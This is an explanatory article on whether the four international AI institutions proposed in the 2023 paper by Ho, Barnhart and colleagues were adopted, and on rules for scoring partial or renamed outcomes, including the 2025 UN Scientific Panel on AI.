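# Were the international AI institutions proposed in 2023 adopted? How to score partial, renamed and late outcomes

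## The four institutions proposed in 2023

In July 2023 eleven researchers described four international institutions that might help govern advanced AI, meaning highly capable, general-purpose systems. A Commission on Frontier AI would assess the technology's opportunities and risks for governments. An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set standards, a Frontier AI Collaborative would widen access to the best systems, and an AI Safety Project would research how to make them safe. More than three years later, it is hard to say whether anyone has adopted these ideas.

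In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, but nothing called a Commission on Frontier AI exists. People who agree on every fact about the Panel may still score the Commission differently, as a failure if they look for the name or as at least a partial success if they look for the work. To agree on a scoring rule, they need a clear account of what the eleven researchers put forward, which was more tentative than the word "proposal" suggests.

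*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) has eleven authors, from AI companies and universities. Lewis Ho, Joslyn Barnhart and Allan Dafoe worked at Google DeepMind and Miles Brundage at OpenAI, two companies that such institutions would have to deal with. Gillian Hadfield of the University of Toronto was also an OpenAI contractor. Yoshua Bengio, a prominent machine-learning researcher, came from the Université de Montréal and the Mila institute. The others were Robert Trager and Duncan Snidal of Oxford, Allison Carnegie of Columbia, Margaret Levi of Stanford and Rumman Chowdhury of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. None gave a government affiliation, although states would have to found and pay for the institutions.

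### The calls of spring 2023

By July the idea of a world body for AI had been circulating for months. In March Rees, Sondhi and VijayRaghavan (2023) published *G20 must set up an international panel on technological change*, asking the G20, then under India's presidency, to start an international study of rapid technological change. Ho and colleagues cite the article as a forerunner of their Commission.

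Several more proposals appeared in April. The Berkman Klein Center's *AI desperately needs global oversight* (2023) records a call for a global body to govern generative AI by Chowdhury, who soon afterwards co-authored the 2023 paper. Marcus and Reuel published *The world needs an international agency for artificial intelligence* in The Economist. According to The Decoder's *Researchers and Google CEO call for global regulation of AI*, they wanted a neutral non-profit backed by governments, large companies and society at large, and suggested modelling it on either the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which has inspection rights, or the milder International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). Wright (2023), in *The world's very big AI test*, noted that a Financial Times article of the same month suggested handing some kinds of AI research to an intergovernmental organisation.

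In May Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Gary Marcus both asked a US Senate panel for an AI regulator, preferably an international one, as The Christian Science Monitor's *ChatGPT CEO to Congress* reported. Altman and two colleagues then proposed in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) that any project above some threshold of capability or computing power come under an international authority. The authority could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment. Companies might begin with voluntary steps, and individual countries might follow. The Elders, a group of former heads of state and other senior figures, urged governments to ask the International Law Commission, through the UN General Assembly, to draft a treaty establishing an AI safety agency.

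On 12 June, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told reporters that he would look favourably on a UN agency for AI along the lines of the IAEA (Lederer 2023, *UN chief terrified of AI becoming a ‘monster’ of hate and lies*). He added that only member states, not his secretariat, could create such an agency, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Secretary-General Urges Broad Engagement from All Stakeholders*.

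OpenAI and the Elders had something close to a nuclear inspectorate in mind. Ho and colleagues were much less enthusiastic in their July 2023 paper, where they attribute the question of intrusive oversight, such as inspections of large data centres, to "some observers" and leave it open. The absence of AI inspectors therefore counts heavily against OpenAI's May proposal and far less against the July paper, although people often treat the two as one.

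### Eight functions and the starting point

Ho and colleagues first identify eight tasks, which they call functions, and then group them into organisations. Four functions concern science and technology, and four concern rules and their enforcement. They also name the international efforts that already existed. Those efforts are the baseline, so a later body can count as adoption only if it adds to them.

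| Function | Proposed home | Existing efforts, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct or support AI safety research | AI Safety Project | UK and US plans, still exploratory |
| Build consensus on opportunities and risks | Commission on Frontier AI | OECD, GPAI, G7, ITU |
| Develop frontier AI | Frontier AI Collaborative | None in operation |
| Distribute and enable access to cutting-edge AI | Frontier AI Collaborative | None named |
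| Set safety norms and standards | Advanced AI Governance Organization | ISO/IEC |
| Support implementation of standards | Advanced AI Governance Organization | Little |
| Monitor compliance | Advanced AI Governance Organization, possibly | Little |
| Control AI inputs | Unclear | Semiconductor export controls |

Consensus-building was the field with the most existing efforts. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy economies, had its AI Principles and a policy observatory. The Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), a grouping of governments and experts, was publishing expert reports. The G7 had begun its Hiroshima Process on AI, and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, ran an initiative called AI for Good. A scientific panel founded after 2023 has to add something to this work. A new safety research body has to add much less, because the authors could name only two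 earlier efforts, both still proposals, the UK Foundation Model Taskforce and the US Multilateral AI Research Institute. They thought either might grow into a multilateral effort.

On standards, the paper lists early work by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which write technical standards, and reports little implementation support, oversight or certification anywhere. It also lists export controls by the United States, Japan and the Netherlands, which were blocking sales of certain AI chips and chip-making equipment to China. These are an odd entry because they restrict an input to AI development but involve no international institution.

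The list is also incomplete. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) includes the Recommendation on the Ethics of AI in the earlier work. All 193 member states of UNESCO, the UN's educational and scientific agency, adopted it in 2021. A scorer who used the 2023 baseline unchanged could mistake a restatement of existing UN principles for progress.

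Control of inputs, meaning the management or monitoring of models, data and computing power, is not clearly assigned to any of the four institutions. Ho and colleagues group it with the Governance Organization's tasks, but their description of that body goes no further than compliance monitoring. Export controls therefore either affect the Governance Organization's score or are irrelevant to all four, depending on how one reads the paper.

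The paper also rates each function "yes", "no" or "maybe" against four objectives: spreading beneficial technology, harmonising regulation, ensuring safe development and use, and managing geopolitical risk. Frontier AI development and safety research never receive a "yes". Safety research gets a "maybe" for safe development and use and a "no" for the other three objectives, even though one of the four institutions is devoted to it. Consensus-building and standard-setting each get two "yes" ratings. Giving the four institutions equal weight in an overall score would add a judgement that the paper does not make.

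### The organisations behind the models

Each institution has precedents in another field. The Commission's main precedent is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), under which scientists assess published research and governments go through the key documents line by line. A recent IPCC assessment had 234 authors from 66 states and drew on 14,000 papers. Ho and colleagues concede that research on the risks of advanced AI was scarce by comparison, and that there was no established discipline to protect the experts from political interests, as climate science does for the IPCC.

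The Governance Organization has three main models, which differ considerably in strength. ICAO sets standards for civil aviation, and states bar flights from jurisdictions that lack its certification. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets rules against money laundering and terrorist financing and checks whether countries put them into law. Many states that are not full members also follow these rules. The IAEA goes further by inspecting nuclear facilities, but its powers are also limited. North Korea expelled its inspectors and left the agency in 1994, as Quartz noted when OpenAI cited the agency as a model. In 2019, the agency's director general said that budget cuts and the spread of nuclear technology had made it hard to keep up with inspections.

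The paper cites two public health precedents for the Collaborative. Gavi, the Vaccine Alliance, funds innovation and negotiates bulk contracts for vaccines in low-income countries, and the Global Fund finances programmes against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria. The paper also cites two nuclear precedents, the IAEA's fuel bank (a reserve of reactor fuel that states can draw on) and the Atomic Development Authority, a plan from the years after the Second World War for international control of atomic technology. Because the paper also cites the IAEA's inspections, the agency is a precedent for two of the four institutions.

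The Safety Project is modeled on CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, and ITER, the multinational fusion experiment. Both pool money and equipment on a scale that few states would take on alone. The 2023 paper treats CERN as a precedent for safety research, not for building frontier models.

### What each institution would need

A scorer needs to know which features of an institution matter most, but Ho and colleagues don't rank them. Their wording gives some guidance. They write that a body "should" or would "need to" do some things, while for others they write "may" or "could", or add "more speculatively". Based on this wording and the core task they give each body, the features rank roughly as follows.

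| Institution | Essential | Optional | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Intergovernmental standing; expert assessment of both opportunities and risks; scientific rigour; a buffer between experts and policymakers | Approval of texts by consensus; conferences and research agendas; a common conceptual framework | Whether broad political representation leaves room for scientific consensus |
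| Advanced AI Governance Organization | International norms and standards; help with implementation; a focus on advanced systems that pose global risks | Compliance monitoring; access to AI or computing power as a reward for joining | Universal membership or a club of aligned states; whether standards can keep pace |
| Frontier AI Collaborative | Access to cutting-edge AI for underserved societies; work on education and infrastructure; a clear mandate for handling dangerous technology | Development of its own frontier systems; entry conditions for states; protective uses, such as repairing security flaws | Whether it would do more good than other development programmes; whether it could share benefits without spreading dangerous systems |
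| AI Safety Project | Large computing resources and engineering capacity; access to models by agreement with leading developers; leading researchers at work together | Intergovernmental form; broad membership at the outset | Whether developers would grant enough access; whether it would draw safety researchers away from them |

Several of these entries are debatable, and those tend to decide the score. Compliance monitoring is the clearest case. The paper describes several options. In the least demanding, states report on themselves, as under the Paris Agreement on climate change. In a stronger version, an organisation checks whether jurisdictions have adopted and enforced good rules, as FATF and ICAO do. In the most demanding, inspectors might visit data centres. None of these options is required. A Governance Organization with no monitoring powers could still meet every essential item in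 its row, which may surprise readers who come to the paper from the OpenAI post.

A remark near the end of the Commission's description makes this proposal harder to score. Ho and colleagues write that fast technological change may call for more nimble responses, such as "less institutionalized and politically authoritative scientific advisory panels". The sentence reads most naturally as describing an alternative to the Commission. But someone could also read it as permission to build a lighter version, and would then see a modest panel more as an adaptation the paper foresaw than as a dilution.

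The paper describes the Collaborative inconsistently. In the abstract it promotes access to cutting-edge AI, in the introduction it "develops and distributes" it, and in the conclusion it "acquires and distributes" systems. In the fullest description it acquires *or* develops them, so development is in the optional column above. A stricter scorer could reasonably make development a requirement, and a programme that only bought access to other people's models would then not meet it.

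The Safety Project need not be intergovernmental. The authors expected "frontier risk-conscious actors" to lead it at first, such as the US and UK governments, AI companies and civil society groups, and wanted broad membership only in the long run. A small coalition would therefore count as a start. One government working alone is harder to count, since the authors describe an international collaboration throughout. Model access, the Project's other main requirement, comes in degrees. Researchers can develop evaluations and red-teaming methods (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) through an ordinary software interface. To study a model's internal workings, they need its weights, the numerical parameters that training produces, though perhaps not those of the newest model.

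### Passages that make scoring harder

Ho and colleagues allow that existing institutions could fill the roles they describe, and they leave open whether new ones would be better. A list of bodies founded after July 2023 therefore cannot settle whether the proposals were adopted. If the OECD or the ITU had taken on all of the Commission's work, that would fit the paper as well as a new organisation would. To identify such a case, a scorer would have to compare the older body's work before and after July 2023.

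"International Institutions for Advanced AI" also suggests that institutions might merge. It calls the Commission and the Safety Project an "obvious pairing", because a body that summarises research could start to conduct it, and vice versa. A Collaborative would probably do safety research anyway and might, with more money, become a leading Safety Project. One organisation could therefore earn marks on two or three rows of the checklist, which a count of organisations would not show.

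The 2023 paper presents its division into four as one of several possible groupings and does not claim that it is the most promising. It also says that its list of functions is not exhaustive. The Carnegie Endowment paper, from March 2024, uses four different categories: scientific understanding, norms and standards, access to benefits, and collective security. The first three overlap with the Commission, the Governance Organization and the Collaborative. The fourth is new and covers destabilising uses of AI, while joint safety research has no category of its own. The Carnegie paper also expects a "regime complex", a set of overlapping arrangements with no single institution in charge. If events followed that forecast closely, a scorer using the 2023 checklist would find parts of all four institutions but no complete one.

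The paper's summary table calls the Governance Organization an "Agency", and *Exploring institutions for global AI governance* (Ho, 2023), the summary that DeepMind published on 11 July, once refers to a "Commission on Advanced AI". A rule that looks for exact titles would therefore rely on names that were not fixed even in the original proposal.

"International Institutions for Advanced AI" calls the four institutions "idealized models" and ends its discussion of each with a heavily qualified assessment. The Commission's aim is "worthwhile in most circumstances", but the Commission might not achieve it. Whether a Safety Project would be the best way to make AI more reliable "remains to be seen". A Governance Organization may be valuable if advanced AI poses misuse and accident risks of global scope and individual states' technical defences cannot contain them. A government that doubts either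 condition can decline to found one without contradicting the paper. "Not adopted" would be a correct description, but it would not mean that anyone had rejected a recommendation, because the paper did not make one.

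## What counts as adoption, and how other fields score partial outcomes

"Was it adopted?" combines at least nine questions, so the same outcome could get a yes or a no. For example, a government could found a body called the Commission on Frontier AI but never appoint an expert to it, or it could pay the OECD to do all of the Commission's work without using the title.

| Dimension | Question |
|---|---|
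| Name | Does the body carry the title in the proposal? |
| Function | Does it perform one of the eight tasks that Ho and colleagues list? |
| Mandate | What does its founding text tell or allow it to do? |
| Authority | Who has to act on its findings or decisions? |
| Membership | Which states, companies or experts take part? |
| Resources | What money, staff, computing power and model access does it have? |
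| Operation | What work has it produced? |
| Date | When did it reach each stage of its development? |
| Cause | Did the proposal help to bring it about? |

Function, mandate and authority are easy to confuse. An institution's mandate is what it is assigned in writing, its function is the work it does, and its authority depends on whether anyone else has to respond. For example, the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress created to find a strategy for securing cyberspace, recommended in 2020 that the US government appoint a national cyber director, and Congress soon set up the office. According to the *2025 Annual Report on Implementation* (Ma, 2025), the office is now a permanent part of government and good at bringing agencies together, but it can only review their budget requests and has no power to align their spending.

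The Solarium Commission also wanted Congress to re-establish its Office of Technology Assessment. Congress has instead relied on the Government Accountability Office and the Congressional Research Service, an arrangement Ma calls inadequate. A scorer who asked only whether any institution was doing the work would still give Congress some credit.

A proposed institution can count as adopted even if the proposal had no influence on its creation. Founders who had never heard of the 2023 paper could create a body that matched one of its models in every respect. Uptake means adoption that happened at least partly because of the proposal, so it needs separate evidence, such as drafts, citations or the founders' testimony.

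### From endorsement to operation

A new institution usually passes through four stages, and it can stop at any of them. The first is endorsement, when at least one government, or a group such as the G7, publicly backs the idea. The second is a charter, a founding text such as a treaty or UN resolution that creates the body and gives it a mandate. In the third stage, the body acquires money and staff. It reaches the fourth stage, operation, once it has produced the kind of work the proposal described, such as an assessment, a technical standard or research results. António Guterres spoke favorably of a UN agency in June 2023, but that doesn't count as endorsement because he was not speaking for a government.

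The G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto has checked since 1996 whether G7 governments keep their summit promises, and it uses a longer scale. The Global Governance Program's *Compliance Coding Manual for International Institutional Commitments* (2026) ranks a verbal reaffirmation of the promise as the weakest sign of compliance at home, below giving an official responsibility for the matter, attending meetings, allocating money, allocating staff, and launching or expanding a programme. Changes to laws and to the cabinet rank higher still, and enforcement ranks highest. In an earlier version of the G7 Research Group's method, the highest level was "full implementation", which meant that a government had substantially achieved the goal itself.

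A body can also drop to a lower stage. The Biden administration re-established a Cyber Threat Intelligence Integration Center, as the Solarium Commission had recommended, but in August 2025 the director of national intelligence announced its closure. Anyone who had scored the recommendation a year earlier would have recorded a success. A useful record therefore gives the highest stage a body reached and its current stage, with a date for each.

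Whether an outcome counts as a failure also depends on the date. In 2009 the G20 promised to phase out fossil fuel subsidies over the "medium term", which the Global Governance Program interprets as five or six years. Until 2014, its coders could give a government credit for cutting subsidies by less than a sixth each year. After that, only governments that had finished or would very soon got the top score. Those close to finishing and taking substantial steps got the middle score, and the rest got the lowest. A government making slow, steady cuts could therefore have lost its good score without changing its behaviour. Ho and colleagues set no deadline for their institutions, so "not adopted" can only mean not adopted by a given date.

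### What a half-finished outcome is worth

Researchers in other fields have graded incomplete results for decades, in very different ways. G7 coders give a government +1 for full or nearly full compliance with a promise, −1 for complete or nearly complete failure, and 0 for most outcomes in between. A 0 can mean that the government started work but did not finish it by the next summit, or that an obstacle outside the executive branch, such as a constitutional limit, hindered it.

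The coders average these scores and often convert the result into a percentage by adding one, dividing by two and multiplying by 100, so 0 becomes 50%. Using this method, *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report* (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026) puts compliance with 20 of the 148 promises from the G7's 2025 summit at +0.61, or 80%. The interim figure, for the period to late December, was +0.49, or 75%. *G7 France*, a publication on the 2026 summit at Évian, gives averages of 78% overall and 74% for digital promises.

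After the conversion, a score of 80% does not necessarily mean that governments kept four promises in five. They would score 50% if they had started on every promise and finished none, but also if they had kept half of their promises completely and ignored the rest.

Political scientists who study election promises use similar categories but count them differently. *The Fulfillment of Parties' Election Pledges* (Thomson, Royed and colleagues, 2017) covers more than 20,000 pledges from 57 campaigns in 12 countries. In most of the countries, coders judged each pledge fully, partially or not fulfilled. For example, a cut from 20% to 17.5% partially fulfils a pledge to lower the basic tax rate from 20% to 15%. The main analysis combines partial and full fulfilment because the researchers working on Italy and Spain had used only two categories.

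In a 2016 manuscript of the article, which covers a somewhat smaller set of 18,743 pledges, Thomson and colleagues found that governing parties had at least partly fulfilled 59% of their pledges. In Germany, 45% of opposition parties' pledges were also at least partly fulfilled, in part because they can overlap with the government's. A high score is therefore weak evidence of influence.

Thomson and colleagues also tested how often their coders agreed. Nine researchers who read the same Canadian manifesto agreed, on average, 74% of the time about which statements were pledges. Seven researchers who judged 40 pledges agreed 93% of the time about fulfilment, although a country specialist had already collected the evidence for them. The two percentages come from different formulas, so the gap between them is only suggestive. But it fits the difficulty with the 2023 paper, whose readers can agree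 about what a body does and still disagree about what the paper proposed.

The Solarium reports are the strictest of these examples. They sort recommendations into "implemented", "nearing implementation", "on track", "progress limited" and "significant barriers", and the headline figure counts only the first category. For the 82 recommendations of March 2020, that figure rose from 22% in 2021 to 48% in 2024, then fell to 35% in 2025 as nearly a quarter of the implemented recommendations lost that status. However, "implemented" requires only a law, an executive order or some other definitive action, so a new office could meet the standard before doing any useful work.

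A half-finished outcome therefore earns half credit from the G7 coders, full credit in the main analysis of election pledges and no credit in the Solarium headline figure. The choice of rule can greatly change the total for the same set of outcomes. In 2025 Ma classed 35.4% of the Solarium recommendations as implemented and a further 34.1% as nearing implementation. With no credit for the second group the total stays at 35%, but half credit would raise it to about 52% and full credit to almost 70%.

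All three scales also put unlike cases into the same middle category. "Nearing implementation" includes recommendations that are partly in force and others that are still in a bill with a clear path to approval. The bill may need only time to pass, but a law that covers half of a recommendation could stay that way permanently. Similarly, one AI body may have the full proposed mandate but not have started work, while another may have worked for two years on half of the mandate. Both are "partial", which is a reason to record a body's stage separately from its features.

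### Existing work and missing evidence

Coders must also decide how to score what was already in place. The Global Governance Program gives full marks to a government that had fulfilled a commitment before the summit and did not reverse it. If the G7 promises to ratify a treaty, a member that ratified it years ago has complied. Thomson and colleagues leave promises to keep things as they are out of their main models, because these are a different kind of promise and governing parties kept 89% of them at least in part.

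The G7 convention makes sense for promises, because a government can break a promise by reversing earlier progress. It would be a poor guide to the 2023 proposals, because under it the consensus-building already under way in July 2023 would have fulfilled the Commission's function on the day the paper appeared.

Scorers must also decide how to treat missing evidence. When G7 coders find nothing after searching every available source, they enter −1, the same score as for a refusal. The HIV Policy Lab grades countries on whether they have adopted recommended HIV policies, and its *Codebook* has a separate category for missing data alongside "adopted", "partially adopted" and "not adopted". A separate category is better for AI institutions too, because a laboratory's agreement to share models with a research body might well be confidential, and failing to find its text would be weak evidence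 that it didn't exist.

Some scales lack a category at one end. The lowest Solarium label is for recommendations that nobody expects to advance soon but that a future crisis might revive, so the scale has no label for a final rejection. The European Commission (2026) rated progress on 58 digital-policy recommendations as "no", "limited", "notable" or "significant", with no label for a completed recommendation. For the 2023 proposals, "none", "partial" and "full" at least cover the whole range, if each is defined.

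### Degrees of borrowing and degrees of law

*Learning from Abroad* (2000), by the political scientists David Dolowitz and David Marsh, distinguishes four degrees of policy transfer, in which governments take policies from other places or from the past. These degrees help to describe what kind of partial outcome a body represents. Copying is direct and complete. Emulation takes the ideas behind a policy but not its details, combination mixes several policies, and inspiration means that an outside example prompted a change without shaping the result.

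For the Commission on Frontier AI, copying would mean creating a body with the membership, tasks and safeguards that the 2023 paper describes. Emulation would mean creating a panel that used the idea of independent expert assessment but had its own procedures. Combination might produce a panel that also ran training programmes taken from another proposal. If a minister read the paper and then founded a national laboratory, that would be inspiration at most.

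The categories assume that borrowing took place, so they are more useful for scoring uptake than adoption. They also make it easy to credit the wrong source. The 2023 models were adapted from older institutions, so the founders of a new AI panel that resembles the IPCC may have borrowed from the IPCC directly, without drawing on the paper.

The other tool concerns legal force. *The Concept of Legalization* (2000), by Kenneth Abbott, Robert Keohane and colleagues, breaks international law down into three dimensions. Obligation is how far a rule legally binds states or others, from an expressly non-legal norm to a binding rule. Precision is how clearly the rule spells out the conduct it requires, allows or forbids. Delegation is how far states have given third parties, such as courts or organisations, the power to interpret and apply the rule, settle disputes and perhaps make further rules.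 Duncan Snidal co-wrote both this paper and the 2023 one.

Each dimension can vary independently. A technical standard may be precise but voluntary, while a treaty may bind its parties to a principle so vague that almost any conduct satisfies it. Calling an AI body "weak" is therefore ambiguous. It could have no binding rules, only vague ones, or no one with the power to apply them, and each of these problems calls for a different remedy.

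Not every proposal requires high scores on the three dimensions, either. The Commission's findings would not be binding, and the Advanced AI Governance Organization needs clear standards but not necessarily binding ones. The Global Governance Program also warns that very precise and binding commitments with short deadlines may lead governments to meet the wording and neglect the underlying problem.

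### Mean and minimum

Once a scorer has judged each feature separately, the overall result depends on how the scores are combined. Suppose a hypothetical AI body gets 1 for function, 1 for membership, 0.5 for resources and 0 for authority, where 1 means that a feature is fully present. The mean is 0.625, which would make the body more than half adopted, but the minimum is 0, which would mean it doesn't count as adoption at all.

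The mean is defensible when strength in one feature can make up for weakness in another. For example, a research project with a small budget may do well if its members lend it staff and computers. The mean also rises when any single feature improves. If the invented body doubled its resources score to 1, its mean would rise to 0.75, but its minimum would still be 0.

But the mean depends on how the scorer draws up the list. If someone split "function" into assessing risks and assessing opportunities, and gave each a 1, the body's score would rise from 0.625 to 0.7 although the body itself had not changed. The mean also treats the step from 0 to 0.5 as equal to the step from 0.5 to 1, when creating a body may be much harder than enlarging it.

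The minimum suits features that a body cannot do without. An inspectorate cannot inspect if no data centre has to admit it, however many member states it has and however large its budget. An average would give it credit for its membership and budget, even though they are useless without access. But with the minimum, a body that lacks one essential feature scores the same as no body, and one harsh judgement can decide the whole result.

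Removing authority from the list of essential features changes the invented body's minimum to 0.5 and its mean to 0.83. Authority is essential for an inspectorate but not for the Commission, which only advises. The choice of essential features can affect the score, especially the minimum, more than anything the body does.

The G7 scores for 2025 show that the mean and the minimum can both hide differences between members. Promises on debt and on transnational repression (the persecution of critics who live abroad) both have a mean of +0.13 and a minimum of −1, but the separate scores show that members were much more divided on repression. On debt, two of the eight members complied fully, five made partial progress and one failed. On transnational repression, four complied fully, one made partial progress and three failed.

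### Five scoring rules

People who disagree about whether governments adopted the 2023 proposals often apply different rules without stating them. Five rules cover most of the reasonable positions.

| Rule | Full adoption | Partial adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Same name | A body has the proposed title | The title differs only slightly, such as "Agency" for "Organization" |
| New international body with the core mandate | An international body founded after July 2023 has the core task in its founding text and is operating | The body has not begun work, or its text covers only part of the task |
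| Function performed internationally by anyone | International bodies, old or new, perform the core task | They perform part of the task |
| Function performed at any level | Public bodies perform the core task, including those of a single state | They perform part of the task |
| All essential features present | Every essential feature is fully present | Every essential feature is at least partly present |

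The Commission's core task is to provide expert assessment of opportunities and risks, and the Safety Project's is to do technical safety research. The Governance Organization's core task is to set standards for advanced AI and help states apply them, and the Collaborative's is to give underserved societies access to cutting-edge systems. The essential features of each institution are those already listed.

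Only work that goes beyond the July 2023 baseline earns credit, except under the same-name rule. Missing evidence is scored as unknown, and every score is dated. None of the rules requires proof that a proposal caused the outcome.

The all-features rule uses the lowest feature score, because the list should include only features that a body cannot do without. Each of the other rules considers only a title or a single task, so there is nothing to average. The four institutions do not get a combined score.

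A body that fully satisfies the new-body rule also satisfies both function rules. A body that exists only on paper gets partial credit under the new-body rule but none under the function rules, which depend on work done. The all-features rule can give different results. An old organisation may pass it, because the 2023 paper allows existing institutions to fill the roles. A new safety institute with the right mandate may fail it because it lacks computing power or access to models.

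## The Commission on Frontier AI and the problem of weaker mandates

Two existing bodies come close to the Commission on Frontier AI. The UN Panel, whose 40 experts assess the opportunities and risks of AI, published its first findings in July 2026. The International AI Safety Report has reviewed the risks of the most capable systems since 2024 on behalf of a group of states. Neither quite matches the 2023 proposal. The UN Panel may not prescribe policies or study military AI, and it relies partly on donations. The Safety Report leaves out the benefits of AI and began with a mandate of only one year. A scorer has to decide whether governments kept the Commission's form without its substance, or whether its designers never asked for much more than these two bodies provide.

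### Hollowed, modest and inactive bodies

A hollowed mandate keeps the form of a proposed institution but drops powers or subjects essential to the proposal, as would happen if an AI inspectorate had no right to enter data centres. A mandate is modest by design if the proposal never included the missing power. An advisory panel that cannot punish governments, for example, is modest by design if it was only meant to advise them. The two kinds of mandate can look alike in their founding texts, so a scorer has to compare each text with the original proposal.

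Several plans for an AI panel were already circulating when UN diplomats began negotiating in January 2025, and some included more than the 2023 paper did. The UN Panel's mandate could therefore fall far short of a 2024 plan and still meet the 2023 proposal in full. Only the 2023 proposal counts when scoring whether the Commission was adopted, but the later plans help show what negotiators knew about and left out.

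A body with a strong mandate can also fail in practice. In 1977 the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations often adopt formal structures because others expect them to, then keep those structures separate from their daily work. They called this separation decoupling. Matt Andrews, Lant Pritchett and Michael Woolcock, who study development, describe a related failing called isomorphic mimicry, in which a government copies the outward form of institutions that succeed elsewhere without gaining the ability to do what they do. An AI panel could copy the co-chairs, working groups and reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) and still give governments nothing they could use. Its mandate might be faultless, so a scorer would have to examine its work to find the problem.

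In *Life, Death, or Zombie?* (2018), the political scientist Julia Gray classed about 52% of the international economic organisations in her sample as alive, about 10% as dead and nearly 38% as zombies, which keep operating but make little progress towards their goals. She links an organisation's vitality to the quality of its staff and the autonomy of its bureaucracy. A scientific panel is a different kind of body, so her percentages are not a forecast for the UN Panel, but they are a good reason not to treat a charter and a calendar of meetings as proof of operation.

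### From an expert report to a UN resolution

In September 2024 the United Nations published *Governing AI for Humanity*, the final report of the Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI. This group of experts recommended a scientific panel, supported by a new AI office in the UN Secretariat. The panel would write an annual report on AI's capabilities, opportunities, risks and uncertainties, quarterly digests on how AI could help to achieve the UN's development goals, and ad hoc reports on emerging issues, especially new risks. The advisory body also wanted to narrow the gap in knowledge between companies with expensive AI laboratories and the rest of the world, partly by having companies share information.

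In the same month, member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation in which they committed to creating the Panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance but left the design of both for later. Costa Rica and Spain led the negotiations, which ended on 26 August 2025 with resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025).

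The resolution dropped the quarterly digests and ad hoc reports as separate duties. The Panel must give governments one summary report a year, "including thematic briefs as it deems necessary". The Panel reads this clause broadly and plans to issue briefs in addition to the annual report as pressing issues arise. These briefs could do much of what the advisory body wanted from ad hoc reports, but the Panel is not obliged to issue them. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* went further than either text, proposing advisory councils for industry and civil society and semi-annual reports from each working group. The resolution lets the Panel set up working groups but consult outside experts only informally.

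The negotiators changed the method of selecting the panel's members several times. The first draft, from March 2025, had two tiers, according to *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* by CADE, a civil-society project that follows digital policy. The Secretary-General would appoint 20 experts to run the work, and the General Assembly would elect 40 advisers to contribute to it. CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* explains that in May the negotiators replaced the two tiers with a single group of 40, chosen by a 20-member appointment committee. Member states would nominate half of the committee, and the Secretary-General would appoint the other half.

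In the final version, the Secretary-General holds an open call and recommends 40 people, whom the UN General Assembly appoints. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, UN staff cannot serve, and candidates must disclose conflicts of interest. The Secretary-General must also give "due consideration" to governments' nominees, a clause missing from the Assembly's fourth revised draft in July. The co-facilitators, Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025), had called that draft final and put it under a silence procedure, so it would stand unless a state objected before the deadline. The Assembly adopted a different text five weeks later, so at least one state probably objected.

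The restriction on military subjects also became firmer during the negotiations. The UN General Assembly's second revised draft mentioned it only when describing the Compact, whose commitments concerned "the non-military domain". The third revision applied it to the resolution itself. The fourth revision and the adopted text apply it to the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue, so it binds the experts directly.

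The Dialogue's mandate was weakened more than the Panel's. The Dialogue is an annual meeting of governments and other interested groups, lasting up to two days, at which the Panel presents its report. The resolution scheduled the first for Geneva in 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*, published by the digital policy observatory Digital Watch, describes a plan for a separate resolution on AI governance, which governments would prepare before a review of the Compact in 2027. In the fourth revision, this became a negotiated declaration. Under the adopted text, the co-chairs of the second Dialogue will only consult governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities. Compared with the earlier drafts, the Dialogue's mandate is a clear case of hollowing. But Ho and colleagues did not propose a Dialogue, so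 this does not lower the Commission's score.

### Votes, money and a first report

The Assembly adopted the resolution on the Panel without a vote. The United States did not request one, though at the same meeting it called for a vote on a text about the Commonwealth of Independent States and was the only country to oppose it, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

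In February 2026, when the General Assembly considered the Secretary-General's 40 nominees for the Panel, the United States asked for a recorded vote and objected to the Panel "as currently constituted". Its delegate called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate and competence, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The Assembly approved the nominees by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China, according to The Pioneer's *UN panel on impact of artificial intelligence*.

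The United States objected that the Panel would do too much, not that its mandate had been weakened. The objection could still weaken the Panel in practice, because its reports would lose one of their most important readers if the American government ignored them. By the Panel's own figures, the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and companies there and in China develop almost all leading general-purpose models. American scientists have still joined the Panel. Two of its 40 members are from the United States, the same number as from China.

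Ukraine supported the Panel but abstained because of one appointment. Its delegate said the expert nominated by Russia had close links to Russian institutions, including a leading state-owned bank. The British delegate asked the members to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports, using evidence and handling disagreements.

The resolution gives the Panel no budget of its own, but provides for a secretariat "within existing resources" and encourages voluntary contributions. The UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies coordinates the secretariat, instead of the dedicated AI office that the advisory body had wanted. In its preliminary report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) thanks Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, and says it could not have carried out its responsibilities without them. The donors are named publicly, but the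 Panel would struggle to operate without their money. Three drafting staff from the United Nations University answer to the Panel on the content of its reports, which gives the experts some control over the text even though the Panel does not employ those staff.

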